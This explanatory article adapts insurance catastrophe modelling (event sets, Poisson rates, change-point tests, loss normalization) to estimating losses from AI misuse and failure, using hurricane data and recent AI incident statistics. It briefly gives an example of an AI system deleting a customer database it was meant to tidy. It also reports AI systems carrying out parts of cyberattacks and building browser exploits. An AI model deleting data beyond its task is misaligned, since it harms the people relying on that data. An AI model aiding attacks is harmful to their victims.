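# Estimating AI risk when past losses no longer represent the future: methods from catastrophe modelling

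## What a catastrophe model computes and what it assumes about the past

A catastrophe model is a computer program that estimates losses from rare, destructive events by simulating many thousands of them. Insurers use these models to set prices, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy and to judge whether they could survive a very bad year. The method was first developed for hurricanes and earthquakes, and modelling firms have since extended it to other kinds of catastrophe. *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a product guide from the modelling firm Verisk, lists terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks.

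Catastrophe models are one kind of risk model, meaning a model that estimates losses. The word "risk" distinguishes them from AI models, which are trained systems such as large language models. Losses from AI models are hard to estimate because the largest are rare or have never happened, and much of the record comes from AI models that people have stopped using. Insurers faced a milder form of this problem more than fifty years ago, and their method, catastrophe modelling, solves one part of it well.

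### Why insurers stopped relying on claims

For common losses such as car accidents, an insurer can average the thousands of claims it pays each year to set the next year's premium. NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, says in its primer on catastrophe models that this approach requires enough data and earlier events that reliably predict later claims. Neither condition holds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

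In *Insurance and the Natural Hazards* (1972), Friedman, of the Travelers Insurance Company's research department, set out the alternative. Friedman argued that insurers need to know what an earthquake comparable to San Francisco's in 1906 would cost if it struck the present city, and that the original loss is of little use to them. A loss record combines the severity of an event with the property in its path, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A severe storm over farmland and a moderate one over a city can cause the same total loss. Hurricane Betsy, in 1965, was no stronger than other Gulf Coast storms, but it became the costliest natural disaster the United States had seen, at nearly $1.5 billion, because its path crossed New Orleans. It would have cost far less if it had passed a few tens of miles to either side.

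Adjusting past losses for inflation is not enough to show what the same event would cost today. Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, put the 1906 loss at $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but cited estimates that the same earthquake would by then cost more than $30 billion. Clark attributed such gaps mainly to population growth and movement.

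Few insurers acted on these arguments until Hurricane Andrew reached south Florida in August 1992. They had come to think a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion, according to a recollection in the trade magazine Insurance & Technology. Within hours of landfall, Clark's firm, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, say the industry did not believe the estimate. The final count was $15.5 billion, and the storm helped to bankrupt eleven insurers. AIR sold catastrophe models, so it had an interest in telling this story, but the regulators' primer gives the same figures. The simulated estimate was about a sixth too low, and one storm cannot show that a probability was right, but Andrew did discredit the belief that losses could not exceed the largest on record.

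Hurricane Andrew also illustrated Friedman's point about mixed records. Its winds, as measured at the time, nearly matched those of Hurricane Hugo, which had cost insurers about $4 billion in South Carolina in 1989 (forecasters later moved Andrew up to the top category). But Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, pointed out that Andrew hit Dade County, which alone held more than half as many people as the whole of South Carolina. Clark complained that insurers were treating as a freak event something they could have expected from looking at a map.

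### The chain from hazard to loss

A catastrophe model separates factors that a claims record combines. The hazard is the process that produces damaging events, and modellers describe it by how often events occur and how strong they are. Exposure is what the events can harm, such as the buildings on a stretch of coast, with their locations and values. The damage function relates an event's strength at a given place to the loss it causes there. (Insurers call this relation vulnerability, which can be confused with flaws in software.) A final financial step applies deductibles and policy limits to calculate the insurer's share of the loss.

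Clark's 1986 hurricane program follows this chain. It used weather data from 1900 to 1985, a period in which 113 hurricanes made landfall in the United States. For each simulated year, the program generates a number of hurricanes and gives each one a landfall point, central pressure, size, forward speed and direction. It then uses meteorological formulas to calculate the maximum wind speed in every postal district on the storm's path. It estimates the expected damage at that wind speed from engineering studies, corrects for the type and age of the buildings, and multiplies the result by the insured values in the district. Over 2,000 simulated years, a hypothetical insurer with about $7.2 billion of insured property had an average loss of $9 million a year and a one-in-100 chance of losing more than $118 million.

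Some segments of coast had no hurricane in the 86 years of records. Clark assumed that hurricanes could still occur there and smoothed the counts along the coastline, so that a quiet segment's estimated frequency partly reflected its neighbours' counts. The simulation therefore contains events that the record does not. These events provide much of its value, but they are also the hardest part to check. No data exist to test a one-in-100-year loss, so Clark proposed testing the model's components instead, by comparing simulated storms with real ones and calculated damage with actual claims where enough claims exist. Clark conceded that confidence in the output can be no greater than confidence in the assumptions.

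### An event set with three events

Modellers usually store the results as an event set, a large table of simulated events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. In *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling*, Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues (2018) built an artificial event set with 55,000 rows to resemble those for European windstorms. Three invented rows are enough to show the arithmetic here. Each has a single loss figure, whereas a real table would give a range of possible losses for each event because nobody knows the damage exactly.

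| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Chance of at least one loss this large or larger in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | $1m | $0.2m | 22.9% | about 4 years |
| B | 0.05 | $10m | $0.5m | 5.8% | about 17 years |
| C | 0.01 | $100m | $1.0m | 1.0% | about 100 years |

The average annual loss is each event's yearly rate multiplied by its loss, summed over all events. Here it is $0.2m + $0.5m + $1.0m = $1.7m. An insurer that collected this much every year would break even in the very long run, before expenses. More than half of it comes from event C, which most people who rely on the table will never see happen.

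The last two columns need a rule for turning rates into chances. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of events when they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

and the probability of none is e^(−λ). Events B and C together have a rate of 0.06, so the chance of at least one loss of $10 million or more in a year is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 5.8%. This is an exceedance probability: the chance that losses in a year pass a given amount. One divided by it is the return period, here about 17 years. A return period is a restated probability and carries no timetable. Event C can strike in two successive years, and a century has only about a 63% chance of containing it at all.

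"Losses in a year" can mean the largest single loss or the year's total, and modellers compute both. The two hardly differ in the small table. The chance of a single loss of $20 million or more is 1.0%, and the chance that the year's total reaches $20 million is 1.1%, because two B events would also reach that total. With thousands of rows the difference can be large, and modellers use simulation instead of working it out by hand. In the standard shortcut, described by Stephenson and colleagues, they draw the year's total number of events from a Poisson distribution with the summed rate (0.26 here), then pick each event from the table with a probability proportional to its rate. Ten thousand simulated years would include about 7,700 with no loss and about 100 with event C.

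Real figures have the same form. Risk & Insurance's *Global Catastrophe Losses Set To Average $171 Billion A Year, Verisk Finds* (2026) reports an average annual loss of $171 billion, a 20-year loss of $309 billion and a 100-year loss of $477 billion for insured property worldwide.

The table also shows why short claims records mislead. An insurer with 20 years of perfect records has about an 82% chance of never having experienced event C. Without C, its claims would average around $0.7 million a year, less than half the true figure. If C had occurred once, the average would be about $5.7 million, more than three times too high. The regulators' primer describes both errors in practice. Historical losses understated hurricane risk before Andrew, and they may overstate it just after a large storm.

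The Poisson rule is weakest in its assumption that events are independent. Seven of Clark's 86 years had four or more hurricanes, while a Poisson distribution with the same average predicts about four such years. Clark used the negative binomial distribution instead, which allows for more spread. European windstorms also come in clusters. Four of them in the winter of 2013/14 cost insurers more than $3 billion in total, though none cost more than $1.4 billion. Stephenson and colleagues would let a shared background condition, such as the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic, raise or lower all the rates in the table together. Banks already do something similar for loans, which default more or less independently until a recession makes them all more likely to default. The choice of how to model clustering matters most for very large yearly totals, where it is also hardest to check. In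 Stephenson and colleagues' experiments, the chance of such a total depended heavily on that choice.

### Where the past gets in

A process is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average rate, do not change over time; otherwise it is nonstationary. A stationary process can still produce anywhere from no hurricanes to six in a year, so one or two bad years are weak evidence that the process has changed. A catastrophe model assumes stationarity in four places, and the assumption can stop holding in any of them separately.

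Exposure is the most familiar source of change. According to Verisk's figures, the value of property in the countries it models grew by about 7% a year from 2021 to 2025, partly because of inflation. At that rate, it would nearly double in ten years. The damage function also becomes outdated as builders change materials and governments change building codes. Friedman designed his simulation to account for both changes: the analyst enters today's buildings and repair costs, and the model simulates past events striking those buildings. But early catastrophe modelling assumed that the hazards themselves did not change. Friedman wrote in his 1972 paper that the character of natural hazards does not change with time, and Clark's 1986 program likewise treats the storm variables as having "stable (time independent)" distributions.

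For weather, the assumption that the past represents the future has become less reliable. In *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew*, Clark (2022) considered it reasonable only "until recently". The article estimates that warming since 1900 has increased hurricane wind speeds by 2.75% and insured losses by 11%. Because the damage function is steep, a small percentage error in the strength of events produces a larger percentage error in losses.

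Outdated rates cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the true rate of event C has doubled to 0.02. The average annual loss rises from $1.7 million to $2.7 million, but the chance of a loss of $10 million or more rises only from 5.8% to 6.8%. Twenty years without C would be likely under either rate (82% under the old one, 67% under the new), so even a formal test would be unlikely to detect the change from such a record.

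### The same terms applied to AI

Losses from AI come from either misuse or failure, which need separate estimates. Misuse is harm a person does with an AI model's help, such as when a thief uses one to find a way into a company's network. Failure is harm from the AI model's own error or unwanted behaviour, such as when a system meant to tidy a customer database deletes it.

In AI misuse, the hazard is attempts to cause harm. Their rate depends on how many people want to cause harm and what an AI model enables them to do. The exposure is the people and systems attackers can reach, and the damage function includes the defences in place. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker chooses a target and changes plans when defences improve, so an analyst cannot estimate the hazard independently of the exposure.

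AI failure also differs from the hurricane case in how exposure affects losses. New houses on a coast raise the cost of hurricanes but not their frequency. For an AI model, exposure is the tasks people give it, and each task is another chance for error, so exposure drives the number of events as well as their cost. Suppose an AI model makes one serious error in five million tasks, and a firm gives it a million tasks a year. The rate is 0.20 errors a year, the same as event A. If a better AI model makes half as many errors per task and the firm, reassured, gives it ten million tasks a year, the rate rises to 1.0 a year. Losses are then five times as high, even though the AI model has improved.

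Losses are also likely to cluster more. Thousands of firms may run copies of the same AI model, so a single flaw can show up at all of them in the same week. Summing their separate Poisson rates would estimate the average loss reasonably well but badly understate the chance of a year with extreme losses.

AI risk can also change much faster than hurricane risk. Warming took more than a century to add 2.75% to hurricane winds. A model generation is the period in which one set of leading AI models is in use before clearly more capable ones replace it. A new generation can alter all four parts of the chain at once: what attackers can do, which errors occur, which tasks people hand over and how well defenders cope. If a generation lasts a year, an event with a yearly rate of 0.01 has a 1% chance of appearing before the record has to start again. An analyst can pool several generations to get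 a longer record, but only by assuming that the rate stayed the same across them, which is uncertain.

Friedman's half of the solution still helps, because an analyst can put today's tasks and defences into the calculation however old the incidents are. The hazard needs a different method, but every method has to assume that something stays constant. When hydrologists argued over whether to abandon stationarity, *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* replied that a series of measurements almost always has some stationary element, whether or not anyone states it. Catastrophe modellers have developed three families of methods, which differ in what they hold fixed. Trend adjustment keeps the past events but restates their losses as if they had happened under present conditions. A near-term event set gives simulated events the rates that modellers expect over the next one to five years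 instead of the long-run average, as hurricane modellers have done since 2006. Conditioned simulation generates events for a stated value of a driving variable, such as sea temperature or AI capability, and assumes only that the relation between that variable and the events stays the same.

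## Deciding whether the record still applies and what has changed

Each of these methods corrects for a change, so an analyst first needs to find out whether the rate has changed and which part of the chain is responsible. Hurricane researchers faced this task in the 2000s. The number of hurricanes in the Atlantic had jumped in the mid-1990s, but the number reaching the United States, which insurers mainly pay for, had not clearly risen.

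### Looking for a change point

A change point is a date at which the average of a series moves from one level to another. To find one, a statistician splits the record at a candidate date and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two sides. In *An objective change point analysis of landfalling historical Atlantic hurricane numbers*, Jewson and Penzer (2006) searched for change points in the number of hurricanes that hit the US coast and found none, although their earlier search of all Atlantic hurricanes had found four, the latest between 1994 and 1995.

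This looks odd because the landfalling storms are a subset of the Atlantic ones. In *Change-point detection in the historical hurricane number time-series*, Nzerem, Jewson and Laepple (2006) checked whether small numbers could explain it. (Nzerem and Jewson worked for RMS, which sells catastrophe models.) The Atlantic had 126 hurricanes in the 25 years from 1970 to 1994 (5.04 a year) and 93 in the 11 years from 1995 to 2005 (8.45 a year). If the rate had stayed the same, each of these 219 storms would have had a 25-in-36 chance of falling in the earlier period, which would put about 152 there. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of a split at least as uneven as the real one is about 0.03%. Landfalls split 31 and 25, where a constant rate would give about 39 and 17, and the chance of a split at least that uneven was 3.6%.

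Nzerem and colleagues set a 1% significance threshold, which the Atlantic series met and the landfall series did not. Both would have met the more common 5% threshold, so the landfall record is weak evidence of a change, not evidence that nothing changed. They also conceded that the Atlantic result somewhat overstates the evidence, because researchers had picked the date of the supposed change from the same data.

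They then simulated 10,000 36-year records with the 1994/95 change included, giving each hurricane about a one-in-four chance of reaching land. The test detected the change in 84% of the Atlantic records but in only 37% of the landfall records, even though the simulated landfall rate had risen by 83%, from 1.24 to 2.27 a year. The landfall rate would have had to reach about 3.5 a year, nearly three times the old rate, for a 90% chance of detection. The change is harder to detect in landfalls because, under a Poisson distribution, a quarter as many storms makes the change a quarter of the size but only halves the random year-to-year variation. The change is therefore half as large relative to that variation.

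Pielke (2009), in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, called this argument "rather academic" and replied that a change nobody can detect has little practical significance. That seems wrong for an insurer. If landfalls rise by 83% and the mix of weak and strong storms stays the same, the average annual loss also rises by 83%, whether or not a test can detect the change.

Pielke's other objection is stronger. Pielke argued that the extra hurricanes had appeared in the far east of the Atlantic, a long way from land, while activity near the coast had followed the landfall record. Four successive 27-year periods from 1901 to 2008 had 48, 54, 37 and 48 landfalls. If Pielke is right, an analyst who takes the new Atlantic rate and assumes that a quarter of storms still reach land will overestimate the risk. Nzerem and colleagues showed that chance is enough to explain the missing change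 point, but their simulation cannot establish whether chance or Pielke's explanation is the true one.

### How long a change takes to show

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. An analyst should calculate it before collecting any data, because it shows whether waiting for evidence is a realistic plan.

Suppose a hazard has long produced 1.5 events a year and the rate rises by 40%, to 2.1. The analyst counts events for T years and declares a change if the count is too high for the old rate. Two requirements determine T: the chance of a false alarm should be at most 5%, and the chance of catching the real change should be 80%. Write λ₀ for the old rate and λ₁ for the new one. When counts are large enough for the normal distribution to approximate the Poisson, the alarm threshold is λ₀T + 1.645√(λ₀T). Under the new rate, the count has an 80% chance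 of exceeding λ₁T − 0.84√(λ₁T). Setting the two equal gives

√T = (1.645√λ₀ + 0.84√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)

Here the square root of T is (2.01 + 1.22) / 0.6, or about 5.4, so T is about 29 years. For incidents that rise from 100 to 140 a month, the same formula gives a T of 0.44 months, or about two weeks. The rate rises by 40% in both cases, so both tests must run long enough to expect about 44 events at the old rate.

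The formula treats the old rate as known exactly, but it never is. If the analyst must estimate it from an earlier record of the same length, the wait roughly doubles. The table also includes event C (the $100 million loss from the three-event table above), with its rate doubled from 0.01 a year.

| Change in rate | Time needed if the old rate is known | Time needed before and again after the change if it is not |
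|---|---|---|
| 100 to 140 a month | 13 days | 28 days |
| 1.5 to 2.1 a year | 29 years | 62 years |
| 0.01 to 0.02 a year | about 800 years | about 1,900 years |

(The last row is rough, because the normal approximation is poor for so few events. An exact calculation with a known old rate gives about 900 years.)

If a generation of AI models lasts a year, analysts can detect a 40% rise in a type of incident before the new generation ends, provided that the incident happened at least 44 times a year under the old one. They can detect a doubling if the incident happened eight or nine times a year. Many small failures and scams are that common, but catastrophes are too rare for analysts to detect such changes in a year, even with better statistical methods.

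The two-week figure assumes that incidents are independent, but AI incidents often will not be, since one flaw can appear at many firms at once. If reports arrive in batches of ten, each with a common cause, 100 reports a month contain only ten independent events, and detecting the same 40% rise takes more than four months.

A rise in small incidents does not necessarily mean a rise in large ones. Small AI incidents relate to catastrophes roughly as Atlantic hurricanes relate to landfalls, and Pielke's objection applies to them too. The growth may be in attempts that never come close to causing a serious loss, such as fraudulent emails that filters block. An analyst who uses the number of small incidents to update the estimated rate of catastrophes is assuming that the share of small incidents that become catastrophes has stayed the same, and needs to justify that assumption separately.

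### When a new rate needs a reason

The record alone cannot show whether the rate of a rare event has changed, so the choice of rate has to rest partly on an argument about causes. Hydrologists have disagreed about how strong that argument must be. Milly and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* that climate change had altered rainfall and river flow enough that water planners should stop assuming a fixed range of variation. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari replied that a nonstationary statistical model needs a known mechanism that determines how the rate will change in future. A trend line through past floods is not enough, because a stationary process with slow natural swings can rise for decades and then fall again. Serinaldi and Kilsby added that a nonstationary model can create more uncertainty than it removes, because the analyst has to estimate more quantities from the same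 few floods.

Discarding old data makes the estimated rate less precise. Forty years of data at 1.5 events a year contain about 60 events, which gives the estimated rate a standard error of about 13%. An analyst who believes the rate changed ten years ago and discards everything earlier has 15 events and a standard error of about 26%. This improves the estimate if the change was large but makes it worse if the change was small. *Predicting landfalling hurricane numbers from basin hurricane numbers* describes a compromise, which is to blend the average rates of the periods between change points in the proportions that minimise the expected squared error.

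But keeping the stationary assumption for want of a better one also has a drawback. *Learning, Catastrophic Risk, and Ambiguity in the Climate Change Era* (Moore, 2024) compared two ways of learning from the same 30 years of New York rainfall, using the same damage function. One assumed that the climate had stayed the same, while the other allowed that it might have shifted, with no information about how. Allowing for a shift substantially raised expected flood losses.

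This happens because losses rise steeply with rainfall. In Moore's estimates, the wettest quarter of years accounts for 65% of the damage. Suppose losses grow with the cube of rainfall, and the heaviest rain is equally likely to be 30% lighter or 30% heavier than in the past. The average loss is then (0.7³ + 1.3³) / 2, or 1.27 times what it would be if the heaviest rain were certain to match the past.

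Moore's result is consistent with the hydrologists' warning. Serinaldi and Kilsby objected to fitting a change that the data cannot support, and Moore's calculation fits no trend. It widens the range of possible climates, which raises the estimate. An analyst who has not identified a mechanism for change can do the same by keeping the old rate as the central estimate, widening the range around it and running the whole range through the damage function.

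AI partly meets the hydrologists' condition. There is a plausible mechanism, since more capable AI models can help with more kinds of attack and take on harder tasks, and researchers measure capability directly. But nobody has measured well how losses depend on capability, so while a rising benchmark score is a good reason to suspect that the old loss rate is out of date, it isn't enough to estimate the new one.

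### Release dates and the pace of AI progress

AI analysts have an advantage over hurricane researchers because they can test for a change at the release date of a new AI model instead of searching the losses for a date. Searching is unreliable because a 36-year record has 35 possible dates for a single change, and anyone who tests all of them at the 5% level will often find a change that is not there. The release date is still only a candidate, because people adopt a new model over weeks or months and competitors may release theirs in the same period.

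Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, makes this sort of comparison. It uses polls from June and September 2026 to check whether cyber incidents had become more common since the launch of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5. The polls showed no detectable increase in the share of US adults affected. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on victims or journalists publishing anything. Its main weakness, as with landfalls, is low statistical power. If two polls each covered 1,000 people and 10% reported an incident in the first, the second would have an 80% chance of revealing a rise only if the true share had reached about 13.6%. A poll of individuals would also miss a rare attack on a bank or a power company.

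*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds such flaws. A jump that large is clear without a formal test. But it is a jump in discovery, and much of it may be the work of defenders. Later losses fall when owners find and fix flaws and rise when attackers reach them first, so the count alone does not show whether the risk rose or fell.

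How often an analyst has to repeat these checks depends on how fast capability grows. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a common measure of capability, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this score as above the earlier trend.

The most detailed evidence that the pace itself has changed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier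 rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AI models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

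Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. The two companies may simply differ, but the measures also differ. METR's main figure tracks the scores of finished AI models, while Google's finding concerns the research process.

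An analyst can use the numbers without settling this. Suppose a generation means a fixed gain in capability that used to take twelve months. At 1.4 times the old pace it takes less than nine months, and at 1.9 times it takes a little over six. Detecting a 40% rise in a kind of incident within twelve months requires about 44 incidents a year, but detecting it within six months requires about 87. Faster progress therefore makes the record go out of date sooner and leaves less time to detect that it has. It makes sense to label each incident with the AI model involved and its capability score as well as the date, since two incidents a year apart may now involve very different systems.

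Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a benchmark becomes too easy, its scores stop rising while AI models continue to improve, and an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the old record still applied.

### A checklist of what may have changed

The right correction depends on why losses or incidents have risen. Hurricane researchers can separate the causes by simulation. Toumi and Sparks (2025), in *The Hurricane Damage Index (HurDI)*, hold exposure and the damage function fixed, give every point on land the same value, and let only the storms change. Their index of average yearly damage rose from 100 in 1989 to 188 in 2024. Most of the long-term rise came from an increase in Atlantic hurricanes, from about five a year to eight. The recent record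 high owed more to intensity, because about as many hurricanes were reaching land as in 2005 but warmer water made them stronger. Reinsurance prices followed a different pattern, peaking after Hurricanes Andrew, Katrina and Ian. A large loss moves prices even when the underlying risk has hardly changed, and the first very large AI loss will probably do the same.

AI incident counts are also hard to interpret because reporting changes along with the risk. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The 2026 count is equivalent to about 200 a year, 2.5 times the 2025 figure, and any test would detect a change. But the database counts published reports, and warns that these show what people noticed and wrote up. Part of the rise could come from greater interest in the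 subject rather than more attacks.

The kinds of attack reported may be more informative than the number of reports. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. General growth in press coverage would not produce that shift, but growing press interest in autonomous attacks could.

Exposure is also changing quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the growth in capacity to run AI agents. With use growing on that scale, total errors could rise even if errors per task fell sharply.

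Defences can become less effective even when nobody changes them. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, a freely downloadable AI model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. A delay in installing updates that was once tolerable can now lead to larger losses.

An analyst can go through the possible causes in the order below.

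| What may have changed | What to check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Whether people now notice, define or publish incidents differently; whether a poll or a firm's complete logs show the same change | A new database or disclosure law can raise the count with no extra harm |
| Exposure | How many tasks people give to AI models, and how many people and systems attackers can reach | Users and computing capacity can grow faster than the tasks that could cause a loss |
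| Hazard | For misuse, the number of attempts and what an AI model adds to them; for failure, errors per task on the same set of tasks | Capability scores can rise without more harm, or stop rising because the benchmark is too easy |
| Damage | The loss from incidents of the same kind and strength, and how quickly defenders detect and stop them | One very large loss can dominate the average |

The analyst checks reporting first because a change in reporting can look like a change in any of the others. Exposure comes next because firms can count tasks and systems directly. An analyst who skips this check will blame the AI model for incidents that come from heavier use. If a firm's monthly incidents rise from 100 to 140 while its tasks also rise by 40%, the test correctly detects a change within weeks, but the AI model's rate of incidents per task is the same as before.

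## Adjusting past losses for trends

Once an analyst knows what has changed, the simplest correction is trend adjustment, which restates past losses under present conditions. It needs little more than public statistics, but choosing the right ones is difficult, and hurricane researchers have argued about the choice for more than twenty-five years.

### Restating one storm

Hurricane researchers call their version normalization, and its most common form comes from a 1998 paper by Pielke and Landsea. Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, use it to restate storms since 1900 under the conditions of 2022:

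D₂₀₂₂ = D × I × W × P

D is the damage reported at the time. I is the growth in prices since then, W is the growth in national real wealth per person, and P is the population growth in the coastal counties the storm hit.

Hurricane Alicia caused $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. By 2022 prices had risen by a factor of 2.48. The total value of American buildings, equipment and durable goods had risen by a factor of 7.40. Dividing that by the growth in prices (2.48) and in national population (1.44) gives a 2.07-fold rise in real wealth per person. The two counties under the storm's strongest winds had 1.87 times as many people. Restated for 2022, the loss is $3 billion × 2.48 × 2.07 × 1.87, or $28.8 billion. Adjusting for inflation alone would give $7.4 billion.

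The price index does not affect this result, because the formula multiplies by price growth and then divides by it inside the wealth factor. That leaves the growth of national wealth (7.40) times the growth of the affected counties relative to the country (1.87 / 1.44). The method therefore assumes that people on the Texas coast grew richer at the national rate.

A variant by Collins and Lowe counts houses instead of people, because housing on some coasts has grown faster than population. It gives almost the same figure for Alicia. Hurricane Frederic caused $2.3 billion of damage in 1979. *Normalized Hurricane Damages in the United States* (Pielke, Gratz and colleagues, 2006) estimates that it would have caused $10.3 billion under 2005 conditions when adjusted by population, or $11.5 billion when adjusted by housing.

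The choice of counties can matter far more. Muller and colleagues put the adjusted loss from the 1900 Galveston hurricane at $58 billion, using the two coastal counties under its strongest winds. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, use a dataset in which the loss is $172 billion because it also includes the county around Houston, whose population has grown 64-fold. The city of Galveston, which suffered the worst destruction, grew by only 26% between 1900 and 2010, so even the lower figure is probably too high.

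The formula also has no factor for the damage function. Muller and colleagues restate Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion loss in 2005 as $234 billion. The reinsurer Swiss Re simulated a similar storm striking New Orleans in 2020, with the city's flood defences rebuilt, and estimated a loss of about $175 billion. Two years of inflation and growth between the two estimates explain part of the gap. But the original loss includes damage caused by the levee failures, and normalization scales up that damage with the rest.

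### The dispute over what remains

If the factors are right, any trend left in the adjusted losses comes from the storms themselves. Pielke and colleagues found no remaining trend between 1900 and 2005, and Weinkle (2018) found none up to 2017. But Willoughby and colleagues found that adjusted damage has grown by 1.06% a year since 1900, a 3.6-fold increase over the whole period. If there were no trend, a rise that steep would occur by chance about 1 time in 17, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

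The disputed trend is small compared with the adjustment. In *Distributions and Trends of Death and Destruction from Hurricanes* (Willoughby, 2012), damage adjusted only for inflation grew by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.7 years. Adjusting for wealth and population as well removed the trend. An error of one percentage point a year in those two factors is therefore enough to create or hide the entire disputed trend. Such errors are easy to make. National wealth figures begin only in 1925, and for earlier years Pielke and colleagues assumed growth of 4% a year, while Muller and colleagues assumed 3%. That choice alone changes the restated cost of a storm in 1900 by about a quarter.

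Some of the likely errors would hide a rise in losses. If the estimate of Galveston's 1900 loss is too high, early losses are overstated and the true trend is steeper than it appears. Stronger buildings have the same effect, because an old storm would do less damage today than the formula gives.

But the two sides use nearly the same formula, and much of their disagreement comes from the losses they put into it. When Willoughby and colleagues applied their method to Weinkle's data, the growth rate fell to 0.66% a year, which chance could easily explain. Weinkle's dataset lists losses of $82 billion for Katrina, $60 billion for Harvey and $35 billion for Irma, while the National Hurricane Center's best estimates are $125 billion, $125 billion and $50 billion. All three storms are recent, so the lower figures flatten the trend.

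Weinkle used them because the government had changed how it compiles losses, and the new figures are not comparable with those for older storms. Pielke and colleagues learned from the center's deputy director that for many years officials had often simply doubled the insured loss. A consistent measure is better for finding a trend, even if it is less accurate for any one storm, but only if it captured a similar share of the damage in every period, and nobody can show that it did. Muller and colleagues, who have the newest dataset, decline to fit a trend because the sources of the damage figures vary so much over time.

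In *We found an Excel file online*, Pielke calls the dataset behind the 1.06% figure fake because it came from an insurance company's website and has no documented origin. Willoughby and colleagues concede that its origin is informal but point to oddities in Weinkle's data, such as 20 storms with identical adjusted losses. Those losses are estimates that Weinkle added for storms with no recorded damage, and they are too small to affect the totals much.

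Missing small storms distort the trend if the analyst fits it to individual storms. Pielke and colleagues count 32 storms before 1940 that reached land with no recorded damage, and only 8 since. Because the early record lacks small losses, its average storm looks more expensive, and a line fitted to the individual storms falls by about 1% a year. Willoughby and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the damage in five-year periods, so that the largest storms make up most of each total. This is better for estimating losses, although each total then depends on very few storms.

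They also analysed the 20 costliest storms separately, since nobody is likely to have overlooked storms that large. Ten of them struck between 2000 and 2022. The Atlantic was in a warm phase throughout those years, but earlier warm phases produced only eight such storms in 44 years, less than half the rate. This is stronger evidence of a change than the fitted trend, though the ranking of storms by cost still depends on the disputed adjustments.

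Weinkle's main defence is that hurricane landfalls have shown no trend since 1900, so correctly adjusted losses should not show one either. But landfalls are too few to reveal a moderate change, as the tests in the previous section showed, and agreement between two noisy series is weak evidence that neither has a trend.

An insurer has to estimate expected losses while the two sides still disagree. If adjusted damage has grown by 1.06% a year since 1900, the expected loss today is about 1.8 times the average of the adjusted record. At 0.66% a year, it is about 1.45 times that average. An insurer that uses the plain average is assuming zero growth, and the evidence does not justify much confidence in that assumption.

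### The actuary's loss trend

Actuaries, who set insurance prices, often fit a constant yearly growth rate to recent claims and use it to adjust old losses to the period they are pricing, rather than building a separate factor for each cause. Most split the calculation into frequency (claims per insured house) and severity (cost per claim), because one can rise while the other falls. If frequency grows by 2% a year and severity by 6%, losses per house grow by 1.02 × 1.06 − 1, or 8.1%. A $10 million loss in 2023 then becomes $13.7 million in 2027 for the same number of houses.

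A fitted rate conveniently includes every cause of growth, known or unknown, but the analyst has to understand the causes to judge whether the growth will continue. Losses from thunderstorms, including hail and tornadoes, are an example. Modellers at RMS (2018) examined more than a million US claims and found that they were growing much faster than general inflation. Risk & Insurance's *Hail, Tornadoes and Wind* reports that insured thunderstorm losses grew 8.9% a year from 1990 to 2022. It cites a Swiss Re estimate that about 40% of the increase came from inflation, including building costs, and another third from economic and population growth.

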